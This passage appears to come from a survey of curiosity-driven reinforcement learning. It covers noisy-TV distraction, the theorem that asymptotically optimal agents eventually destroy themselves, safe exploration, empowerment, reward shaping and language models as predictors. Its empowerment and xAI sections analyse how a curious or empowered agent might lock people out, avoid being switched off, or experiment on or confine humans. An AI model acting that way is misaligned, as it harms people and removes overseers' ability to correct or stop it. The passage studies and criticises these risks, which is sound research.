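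In one maze, a nearby exit always gave a reward of 1, while a distant exit behind an obstacle gave 0 or 10 with equal probability, so it was better on average. Agents that combined curiosity with varied actions chose the better exit most often. Tinker and colleagues then made the walls near the worse exit change colour at random at every step. Agents with prediction-error curiosity did significantly worse, and some walked in circles watching the walls. Agents with hidden-state curiosity did as well as before. Three further mazes of increasing size gave similar results.

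The protection depends on what the model counts as a hidden state. If the hidden state in the static room includes the digit, every toss changes the agent's belief by 1 bit, and static looks as informative as anything could be. Tinker and colleagues penalize their model for the information it stores about each observation, which may have kept it from storing the random colours. They found their settings by extensive trial and error and leave open how the result depends on those settings and on the size of the hidden state.

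A learned model can also miss information that matters. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that planned using a version of expected free energy, with disagreement among five networks replacing information gain. From real camera images, a probe of the model's internal state ranked a scene with an obstacle above one without it 85 per cent of the time. This fell to 71 per cent after the model had predicted 15 steps ahead. Ranking by the networks' disagreement was right only 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, because all five lost the information about obstacles in the same way. Without direct access to the obstacles' positions, the car avoided none of them. The study tested only one trained model, and the probe was trained only on states based on real images, which may explain part of the decline in its accuracy.

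Furutanpey and Dustdar drop information gain about states altogether, for the reason that the static room illustrates: when an agent can see the whole state, that term rewards randomness. They also drop preferences. Their target is

information gain about the world's rules − λ × randomness of the next state

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their method estimates both parts without learning to predict the next state. In their experiments, the networks that were supposed to measure uncertainty hardly disagreed at all, so the information term came down to a visit count. With the same settings in both worlds, the method caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, slightly more than RND and about twice as many as ensemble disagreement (1.72). In the maze, ensemble disagreement matched RND's perfect score at its best, and the new method did worse than both.

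Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that the dark-room problem doesn't arise for their agent, because it avoids random transitions and has no incentive to stay within a narrow range of states. At λ = 0.5, their target gives 0 in the dark room, −0.5 in the static room and 0.30 in the workshop, so the agent starts by learning about the coin. Once it knows the coin, the workshop's value falls to −0.23 and the agent returns to the dark room. A room that alternated strictly between 0 and 1 would have the same value as the dark room, but the three rooms don't include one.

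## Harm from curious exploration

A curious agent finds out what an action does by trying it, and some actions can't be undone. The curiosity rewards described so far depend on how new, surprising or informative an outcome is, and they are the same whether or not it does harm.

Suppose the workshop also has a lever that either does nothing or melts the coin, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. Pulling the lever gives 1 bit of information, compared with 0.531 bits for the first toss of the coin. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore pulls the lever first, and half the time it destroys its chance to learn about the coin. A more patient agent studies the coin until it has almost nothing left to learn from it and then pulls the lever, so the coin's owner may still lose the coin.

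### Agents that must try everything

Much reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and proves that a standard guarantee of good performance then becomes dangerous.

In their setting, the agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. After a history h, the value of a policy π in an environment ν is its expected future reward, with the reward rₖ at each later step k weighted by γₖ:

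V(π, ν, h) = E[ Σ γₖ rₖ ] / Σ γₖ

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the value between 0 and 1. V*(ν, h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point on. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities,

V*(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over the agent's life goes to zero. Both compare the agent with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent stuck in an inescapable trap can pass the test, since no policy would do better there.

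The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption about the true environment μ:

lim sup V(π, μ, h) < 1 with probability 1

This means that the agent never gets arbitrarily close to a future in which every reward is maximal, though it may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often.

From these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues derive their "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, then for any computable way of acting and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often act that way for m steps from that situation.

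The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent always has a red button within reach, but presses it five times and never again. A second environment is identical to the real one until the sixth press, after which every reward is maximal. Everything the agent has seen fits both environments, so it behaves the same in both. In the second, it could reach a value of 1 at any time by pressing the button, but its actual value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any number of presses.

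The theorem follows quickly. An event E is accessible infinitely often if there is a computable policy that, from some recurring situation, causes E within a fixed number of steps with a probability of at least ε. By the lemma, the agent follows that policy infinitely often. After n separate attempts,

P(E has not happened) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

which goes to zero. If ε is 0.01, the bound is about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand attempts. With probability 1, then, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For a weakly optimal agent, it either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

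The title comes from taking E to be the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its destruction, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it couldn't destroy itself. E could also be a fire that burns down the agent's building. Such an agent will eventually start the fire unless something, such as a locked door, permanently prevents it from doing so.

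One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a high enough place would make it possible to fly. The idea seemed unlikely, but the only way to find out was to jump, and an asymptotically optimal agent has to do so.

### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter had earlier designed an agent of exactly this kind. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, they call it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Most of the time Inq takes the action that its current beliefs favour. Otherwise it follows an "expedition", a plan for the next m steps that maximises expected information gain. At each step, its probability of taking the next action of a given m-step expedition is

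min{ 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant that sets how inquisitive it is. The first term caps the probability at 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/36 for each action of a three-step one. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue, so it rarely completes a long expedition.

Inq explores less and less as it runs out of things to learn, but it never stops. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times in its first million steps, and it will always explore again at some later step.

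According to Cohen and colleagues, Inq's way of exploring eventually gets it destroyed or incapacitated, even if the No Heaven assumption is false. Inq borrows its expeditions from Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeking agent, which avoids inescapable traps, but Inq counts only the information it will gather before an expedition ends. On a one-step expedition, Inq would pull the lever in the workshop, because it ignores the information it would lose afterwards.

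The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and an agent that runs for a year might well come to no harm. If an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and each exploration has a 10 per cent chance of destroying it, the agent has about a 24 per cent chance of surviving its first million steps and a 6 per cent chance of surviving its first trillion.

### Agents the theorem does not cover

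The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. AIXI maximises expected reward under its beliefs and may eventually decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which a safe action always gives a reward of ½. A second action gives 0 at first and has a 50 per cent chance of starting to give 1 at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, any later attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent should never try again. It may then miss a reward of 1 forever. The agent could also make a fatal experiment before it stops exploring.

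The proof also relies on the agent treating every computable environment as possible. If a designer rules out in advance that the sixth press of the button leads to heaven, the agent loses its reason to make that press. The theorem is about agents that pursue a reward from their environment, so it doesn't apply to an agent that seeks only information.

A third approach is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. They prove that its probability of deferring goes to zero and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The mentor must be trusted to avoid danger, but doesn't have to be an expert at the task.

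Mentee was tested in a maze like Aslanides's, with dispensers that gave 1 point at a time and traps that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed Inq, two other asymptotically optimal agents and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on only about 6.7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee still isn't guaranteed to be safe overall, because it could end up in a disaster while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

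### Dancing with skulls

Game agents are attracted to danger long before any limit theorem applies. In a section called "Dancing with skulls", Burda and colleagues report that their Random Network Distillation agent often collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge and then began to interact with deadly objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Its behaviour in Pitfall! was similar.

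They tentatively suggest this happens because such situations are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them and keeps earning a novelty bonus for them. In one recorded game, they matched four spikes in the bonus to losing a life and eight to narrow escapes.

The agent probably took these risks partly because its training counted the novelty it could still find after "game over". Burda and colleagues trained it this way because such agents had explored more, with one run finding 21 rooms. They compare this to a player who risks a tricky jump towards a secret room, knowing that the only real penalty for failing is having to replay the beginning. Dying did stop the agent from collecting more game points, but few were left by the time it was dancing with skulls. The curious humanoids that jumped off a cliff could also start again, which a physical robot usually can't do.

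*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested agents with different intrinsic rewards in a grid world with walls, slippery ice and lava that ended the episode. Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain discovered more of the grid than any other, but it often died. Sliding on the ice was random, and the agent kept returning there to learn the probabilities of where it would slide, sometimes sliding into the lava.

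### Curiosity under safety constraints

Several recent methods let an agent be curious only within limits, usually by combining cautious planning for safety with optimistic planning for information. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a set of possible models of how the world works. The agent considers only plans that would be safe under every model, and picks one that leads to informative states under at least one model. If it doesn't reach those states as predicted, it still learns from the error. Each trip begins in a region known to be safe and returns there.

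*ActSafe* (2024) tested a similar combination on simulated tasks, including swinging up a pendulum. Its agent incurred no safety costs while learning, whereas a version that planned with the average model, without the pessimism, incurred some. In another comparison, both ActSafe and an unconstrained curious agent covered the state space well, but only the unconstrained agent crossed the safety boundary. ActSafe's greater safety came with a lower final reward.

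Safety also slows learning. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) ran the same learner with safety thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, where a larger number permits more risk, and with no limit. The looser the threshold, the faster the learner gained information.

A related approach penalises danger instead of rewarding discovery. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes MICE, a method that gives the agent an intrinsic cost based on its memory to correct a tendency to underestimate risk. With MICE, simulated robots that had to run under a speed limit committed no violations during training and learned at least as fast as with the comparison methods. A fixed penalty was less reliable, since raising it from 3 to 5 led to more violations.

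These are good results for hazards that a designer can write down, such as exceeding a speed or crossing a boundary. The zero in each case counts only violations of the stated constraint. If nobody has told the agent that the coin in the workshop is valuable, a plan that melts it counts as safe. The methods also need a safe place to start and a set of models that includes the true one. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes that the agent lacks this kind of advance knowledge, so these results don't contradict it.

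### Empowerment

Empowerment is a reward for influence over one's future inputs. Mantiuk and colleagues define it for a state s as

empowerment(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

where A is the agent's next action, S′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about what comes next. It equals the entropy of the next state minus the entropy that remains once the action is known. An agent that observes only part of the state can use its inputs in place of S′.

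A high score requires varied outcomes that depend reliably on the action. The table gives the score for the next input in some invented situations.

| Situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Locked in the dark room | 0 bits |
| Locked in the static room | 0 bits |
| A switch that always sets a lamp on or off | 1 bit |
| A switch that works nine times in ten | 0.531 bits |
| A reliable switch, but someone else resets the lamp at random half the time | 0.189 bits |
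| Two lamps with reliable switches | 2 bits |

The dark room scores nothing because the next input is the same whatever the agent does, and the static room scores nothing because the agent can't affect the toss. An agent that can reach the lamps therefore has a reason to leave both rooms. Unlike information gain, this reward doesn't run out, so the switch is worth 1 bit per step even after the agent knows exactly how it works.

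Empowerment is a poor guide to unfamiliar places, though. In the world of ice and lava, Mantiuk and colleagues' empowered agent stayed in its starting state and never died. It began by treating all outcomes of an untried action as equally likely, so it probably calculated that it would have no control elsewhere. A second agent, which learned its own description of the world from images, explored the starting room but couldn't get through the narrow exit. Combining empowerment with information gain worked better than using either alone. The agent that used both explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable areas once it recognised them, so it made more discoveries per death. The advantage was smaller for the agent that learned from images.

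The table also shows how this reward could lead to harm. A second switch doubles the reward, and so would a key or password that gave the agent the same amount of extra influence. The person who keeps resetting the lamp reduces the agent's reward by 0.811 bits per step, and the agent could regain that by locking them out. An agent that plans ahead would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then have no influence over anything.

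Whether an empowered agent would seek power over people depends on what else is available. A screen on which it can turn each of 30 pixels on or off is worth 30 bits per step, far more than most things it could do with a person, so it might spend its time drawing. Like a delusion box, the screen lets the agent control its inputs but not much else. The agent would still have a reason to stop anyone from taking the screen away.

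### Would a curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a safety measure for xAI, the company he started in 2023. In a talk that July, he argued that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting (Fortune, 2023). Musk also hoped that curiosity would avoid the question of whose morality to program into an AI, according to a longer quotation in Scott Alexander's essay *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

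Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe should want to see how humanity develops. Eliminating people would free up resources for only a tiny number of extra, similar robots, and would lose the information associated with humanity. He added that understanding requires many kinds of intelligence, so the AI should value variety as well as quantity. He presented this as a matter of probability and said that an AI might not adhere to the mission.

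The best part of the argument is that human extinction would permanently close off a source of information. Orseau and colleagues' agent similarly avoids traps to keep its access to information. Humanity also keeps changing, so it might go on producing new information long after a fixed object had become boring. A curious AI that understood this would have some reason not to wipe everyone out.

But an AI that protects people for this reason values them only as a source of information. Alexander points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks. The LessWrong forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that such an AI might leave poverty and disease in place to see how people cope.

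A curious agent can get more reward from experimenting on people than from leaving them alone. Suppose it has two equally likely theories of human behaviour that differ only in what people do when they are starving. Watching well-fed people for any length of time gives it no information about which theory is right, while starving some of them could give it up to 1 bit.

An AI could also find humans interesting and still confine them. When Patel objected that people trying to understand the universe don't help chimpanzees spread, Musk replied that people have set aside protected zones for chimpanzees. A reserve keeps a species alive, but people decide where the animals live and how many there are. Musk said in the same interview that humans would not control an AI vastly more intelligent than themselves.

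A curious AI might also replace people. Patel suggested that people may be less interesting than whatever an AI could make from the same matter. Musk's answer assumes that the AI would otherwise make more copies of one robot, but as Patel noted, it could build a million different kinds. Even if it kept humans as one kind among many, it might need only a sample of them. The eight-billionth person would probably add little to a general theory of human behaviour, just as each toss in the workshop teaches the agent less than the one before. An AI that cared about every individual life story would have more reason to keep everyone, but Alexander thinks it might decide that scanning people and running simulations would take fewer resources.

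The argument also depends on the AI finding the same things interesting as people do. An agent with a prediction-error bonus would watch static rather than people, and Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would be best satisfied by something equally dull. According to the LessWrong post, human curiosity is closely tied to human values, since people care more about gossip than about the electrons in carbon. Specifying that kind of curiosity would then be about as hard as specifying human values directly, which is the problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

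*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths, so an AI that valued truth above all would have better uses for the resources they need. It also argues that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after being told not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims. This is evidence that instructions can have unintended results, but it offers little evidence about an AI trained to be curious.

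Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI that was curious above all else would have no reason to obey.

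## Distraction from the assigned task

Most curious agents also have a task. With the weighted sum of task reward and bonus described earlier, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as a common approach, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( task rewardₜ + β × bonusₜ ) ]

where β is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. The policy with the highest sum may do the task badly or not at all.

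Suppose each visit to the workshop earns a task reward of 0.6, and the agent also receives a bonus equal to the surprisal of each digit, weighted by β. Once the agent has learned the coin's probabilities, the workshop gives 0.6 + 0.469β per step on average and the static room gives β. At β = 1, the workshop gives 1.069 and the static room gives 1, so the agent does its task. At β = 2, the workshop gives 1.538 and the static room gives 2, so the best policy is to watch static forever and earn no task reward. The best policy switches at about β = 1.13. If the task were in the dark room instead, it would switch at β = 0.6, so a weight between 0.6 and 1.13 would keep the agent on task in the workshop but not in the dark room.

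A bonus that fades, such as one based on visit counts or information gain, distracts the agent only temporarily, but training may end before the bonus runs out.

### Gains and losses in Atari games

Montezuma's Revenge helped make exploration bonuses popular, but agents can learn many other Atari games without them. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested the Rainbow learning algorithm with four bonuses (RND, ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count) and with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent gets no bonus and occasionally takes a random action. They used 60 games and trained the agent for 200 million frames per run.

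In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy. In the other six games with rare rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy did significantly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by roughly as much. The table gives scores after 50 million frames for some of the games where the differences were large.

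| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-count (CTS) | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 | 60.5 |

The overall result stayed the same when Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five other games, so the losses may not be due to the original weights, which were chosen to suit Montezuma's Revenge. The only method that clearly improved on ε-greedy across all the games adds noise to the agent's network without changing the reward. The researchers suggest that Rainbow may make a bonus partly redundant, because Rainbow replays rare and important experiences more often. A weaker learner might therefore gain more from a bonus.

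A low score doesn't prove that an agent was chasing its bonus, but *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) describes a small test in which the distraction is easier to see. The agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at a spot at the top of a map. Red dots along a corridor at the bottom move to new random places in each episode, so RND keeps giving a bonus for seeing them. The agent with RND did worse than one with only the task reward.

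### Abandoned frontiers

A bonus that runs out can also make an agent lose track of places worth exploring. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this detachment and illustrate it with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes:

1. The agent happens to enter the west maze, and the bonus leads it through about half of it.
2. A few random actions take it into the east maze, which is also full of bonus, and it explores all of that.
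3. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers a bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus on the way there.
4. Its network has probably forgotten the route, because training on the east maze has overwritten it.

If the task's goal is at the far end of the west maze, the agent may never reach it. Letting the bonus grow back wouldn't solve this, because the agent could repeat the same cycle indefinitely. *First return, then explore* (2020) also makes this point.

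Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of the situations the agent has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. In Montezuma's Revenge, this scored 43,763 points on average without game-specific knowledge, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier agents with intrinsic rewards. The result is consistent with detachment but doesn't show that detachment alone held the earlier agents back, because Go-Explore could also reset the game to a saved position during training, which removes much of the difficulty of getting back.

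### Recent results from grid worlds

Studies from 2025 and 2026, mostly in much smaller worlds, still find that a bonus helps with some tasks and hurts with others. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that an agent can at least sometimes learn without a bonus, to see what the bonus changed. They tested visit counts, ICM and a reward for varied actions, each with and without a correction meant to keep the bonus from distracting the agent from its task. They ran each agent ten times per task.

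In a task with a locked door, the agent without a bonus failed in two runs, while agents with visit counts or ICM always succeeded. In a larger version, only agents with visit counts ever succeeded. But in a task with four connected rooms, five of the six kinds of agent with a bonus earned less on average than the agent without one, and they didn't cover more of the grid. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues had tuned each bonus's weight by hand for each task, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain these results.

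Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, ran an agent with the ICM curiosity bonus 50 times in each of four mazes. With two rooms, it ended slightly below an agent with no bonus. The bonus helped with three or four rooms, but its advantage almost vanished with six. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, so each turn reveals something it couldn't have predicted, and turning works much like a noisy TV. The larger the maze, the more time the agent spent turning instead of crossing rooms.

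Blad and colleagues kept ICM's networks but changed the bonus to reward observations that affect the parts of the prediction model already changing in a consistent direction. Noise pushes the model in inconsistent directions, which cancel out. This agent solved the six-room maze, so at least some of the distraction came from the choice of bonus. The researchers add that any intrinsic reward can still pull an agent away from the best policy for its task, and suggest reducing the reward's weight over time.

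### Fading, separating and constraining the bonus

Some bonuses shrink without the designer's intervention. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents rewarded by visit counts acted less randomly as the counts grew and they settled on the best policy. With other bonuses, the designer can lower the bonus weight β to zero on a schedule, leaving only the task reward.

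Reducing the bonus on a schedule can fail in the games that need it most. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) steadily reduced the weight of RND in Montezuma's Revenge to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped quickly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. A schedule also can't adapt to the game. In Carnival, performance jumped near the end of training when Chen and colleagues' method increased the bonus's influence again.

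Another remedy is to train one policy to explore, then use the experience it collects to train a second policy on the task. The second policy never receives the bonus, so it isn't trained to pursue it. But it has to learn from actions the first policy chose, which many algorithms can't do well. Chen and colleagues tested a version that keeps the two policies similar. Across Atari games, it was no more likely than an ordinary weighted sum of the task reward and the bonus to outperform training on the task reward alone.

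Chen and colleagues' own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adds a constraint. The agent may pursue the bonus only if it earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task would. Nobody knows what that best policy earns, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a stand-in. The main policy receives

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and EIPO raises α when the main policy earns less task reward than the stand-in, and lowers it when it earns more. The two policies take turns collecting experience.

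Across 61 Atari games, RND with a fixed weight had an estimated 0.49 probability of beating the task reward alone, so the bonus did not help overall. EIPO with RND had an estimated 0.65 probability of beating the task reward alone and 0.59 of beating a fading bonus. In the games where RND already helped, EIPO did about as well as RND.

If the second policy, which serves as the stand-in, is stuck at a mediocre score, the main policy can satisfy the constraint with a mediocre score too. Gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with ICM, possibly because the settings they had chosen didn't suit ICM.

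### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping adds a reward that can't change which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, the dark room has a potential of 0 and the workshop has a potential of 1. The agent receives a reward of 0.9 for going from the dark room to the workshop, −0.1 for each further step in the workshop, and −1 for going back to the dark room. If it goes to the workshop and stays forever, the later rewards have a discounted total of −0.9, which cancels the reward for entering. If it goes back on the next step, the discounted reward for leaving is also −0.9.

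This works for any path. When we add up the discounted rewards over T steps, all the potentials in between cancel, leaving

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential at the end is zero, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping can therefore encourage the agent to try the workshop early in training without making it more valuable in the end.

An ordinary curiosity bonus breaks this rule in two ways. First, it rewards the agent for visiting the static room without ever subtracting that reward. A potential could also give a reward of 1 for every step in the static room, but only by subtracting the discounted total of those rewards on entry. Second, the bonus depends on the agent's history, since the same move earns less reward once the agent has made it many times. A potential that depends only on the state can't represent that. *Intrinsically-Motivated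 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that intrinsic rewards may change which policy is best.

Researchers have tried to convert bonuses into a form guaranteed not to change which policies are optimal. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) let the agent collect its bonus during an episode and cancel it with a penalty at the end. This prevented a bad final policy in two small worlds, but in the 2025 tests on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never scored a point. Because of discounting, the final penalty has to be much larger than the bonuses it cancels. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a final penalty of about 23,000.

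Subtracting each bonus one step later avoids such penalties, but it also did significantly worse than plain RND. In the grid worlds of Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, a correction from the same family had mixed effects. When the bonus was based on visit counts, the correction raised the number of successful runs from four to six in the large locked-door task but lowered it from ten to seven in a task with two coloured doors.

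The 2025 paper's new method interferes less. It estimates how much task reward and how much bonus will follow each action, and adjusts the bonus only if the bonus would change which action looks better for the task. A version that phased in these adjustments during training beat plain RND (p = 0.038). The adjustments depend on the agent's estimates, which are poor early in training, and the guarantee applies only once learning has settled.

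### When the best policy is harmless but the agent fails

An agent may also fail to find the best policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. The intrinsic reward at each step was the fall in the agent's "drive", the sum of the squares of its needs. This reward is almost the shaping formula, with the negative of the drive as the potential. The drive started at 0.75, so no agent could collect more than 0.75 in intrinsic reward per episode.

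Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. On all 200 sampled layouts of the locked-door task, the best strategy was to use this action once or twice and then solve the task, for a total of at least 1.46. The trained agents got only about 0.7. They learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the extra action, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

In some settings the agents pressed the button less often than a random agent would, and their behaviour stayed close to random throughout training. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3. A proof about the best policy therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar precaution with language models by capping its bonus and phasing it out, even though the bonus already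 leaves the best policy unchanged.

### The dilemma for a predictive agent

A predictive agent needs a bonus for a second reason, to keep it out of the dark room. Suppose the agent pays a penalty equal to its surprisal at every step, receives β times its surprisal as a bonus, and earns a task reward of 0.4 in the workshop. Once it knows the coin, its average rewards are

| Weight β | Dark room | Static room | Workshop |
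|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |

The agent does its task when the weight on the curiosity bonus is between about 0.15 and 1.75. It watches static at higher weights and sits in the dark room at lower ones. Fading the bonus to zero ends the distraction, but the agent eventually leaves for the dark room because its task reward is less than the 0.469 bits of surprisal that each visit to the task produces. If the task reward were only 0.05, the weight would have to stay between about 0.89 and 1.09 to keep the agent on its task.

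Potential-based shaping can't help here because it preserves the best policy, which without a bonus is to sit in the dark. A constraint like EIPO's has the same problem if the objective it protects includes the surprisal penalty.

At β = 1, the bonus and the penalty cancel, leaving only the task reward. A designer could get the same result more simply by separating the model from the controller, as Schmidhuber did, and rewarding the controller only for the task. The agent may still do nothing if the task reward is hard to find. Pitfall! has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. Ecoffet and colleagues report that agents trained on the score alone learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

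## Predictability and curiosity rewards in language models

The Pitfall! agents could stand still because they chose their own moves, but a language model in pretraining doesn't choose its text, which is fixed in advance. Suppose half of the training text is a single repeated letter, with a loss of 0 bits per token, and the other half is prose, with a loss of 3 bits per token. The average loss is 1.5 bits per token. The model can lower it only by predicting the prose better, because it can't get more of the repeated letter.

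The online essay *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls this "postdiction", because the model predicts something that has already happened. Such training gives the model no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. A model could in theory tamper with the computer that stores the answers. Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating how each weight affects the loss, wouldn't reinforce the tampering, because it traces only the intended steps of the calculation. Training by trial and error would reinforce it, because that method keeps whatever lowers the loss.

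A commenter on the essay objected that training might produce a model that plans to affect the real world even without an incentive to do so, because such a model might be the simplest program that predicts well. The author replied that a model without such planning should be simpler still and predict equally well, but wasn't certain of this.

### How output could become input

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, treat language models as active inference agents with a gap between action and perception. A model's output does change the world, since people publish it, carry out its plans, pass it to other software and pick up ideas from it. But a new generation of models arrived only about once a year, and little of what one model had caused reached the training of the next. They list three ways the loop could close, from loosest to tightest:

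1. Text written by a model ends up on the internet, and developers don't filter it out of the next model's training data.
2. Developers train later versions on users' conversations with earlier ones.
3. The model keeps learning from its own outputs and users' replies while it is in use.

Kulveit and colleagues expect developers to move in this direction because customers want models that adapt quickly and act independently. They predict that models would then become more self-aware, much as a person watching dozens of security-camera feeds could find the one that shows them by waving a hand. They also predict that models would develop a drive to make the world match their predictions, even if nobody set out to build an agent. That drive would require successive models to be similar enough, and capable enough, to identify with one another.

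Such a drive would bring the dark-room problem to language models, because a more regular world is easier to predict. The main objection is that gradient descent doesn't reward it. The gradient for a document measures how changing the weights would alter the loss on that document, not how it would alter what people write next year. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, gradient descent rewards learning but not steering. Krueger and colleagues' experiment also supports this objection, since its learners distorted their forecasts only after an outer loop began copying the most successful learners. Language-model developers might create such a loop by accident if they kept whichever training recipe gave the lowest loss on new web text that contained their models' output.

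The world can also come to match a model's predictions even when the model isn't rewarded for causing this. In an example from *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, people secretly watch a model's predictions about share prices. When it predicts a rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its forecasts of rises therefore come true more often, and gradient descent, which only corrects its errors, gradually trains it to stop forecasting falls. The essay suggests telling the model about the purchases so that it can learn the real cause of the rises.

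For ordinary text, this drift could be slow. Suppose people write "big" and "large" equally often in some context, and a fifth of the next model's training text comes from its predecessor. If the predecessor copied that even split, the split would stay even. If it wrote "big" 90 per cent of the time, the share of "big" in the training text would rise to 58 per cent, and the entropy of the choice would fall from 1 bit to 0.98. Human writing would keep the text varied as long as it made up most of the data.

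### Language models as self-predictors

In 2026, some work on AI alignment took the idea further by describing language models as self-predictors. On this view, a model has no reward function, and each token it writes is a prediction of which continuation best fits a situation that includes the model itself.

Actions and goals then become kinds of belief. An action is a belief that is more likely to be true if the predictor holds it, such as "I'm picking up that glass". A goal is a belief that the predictor expects to come true, but only through its own actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal, because the sun will rise whatever the predictor does.

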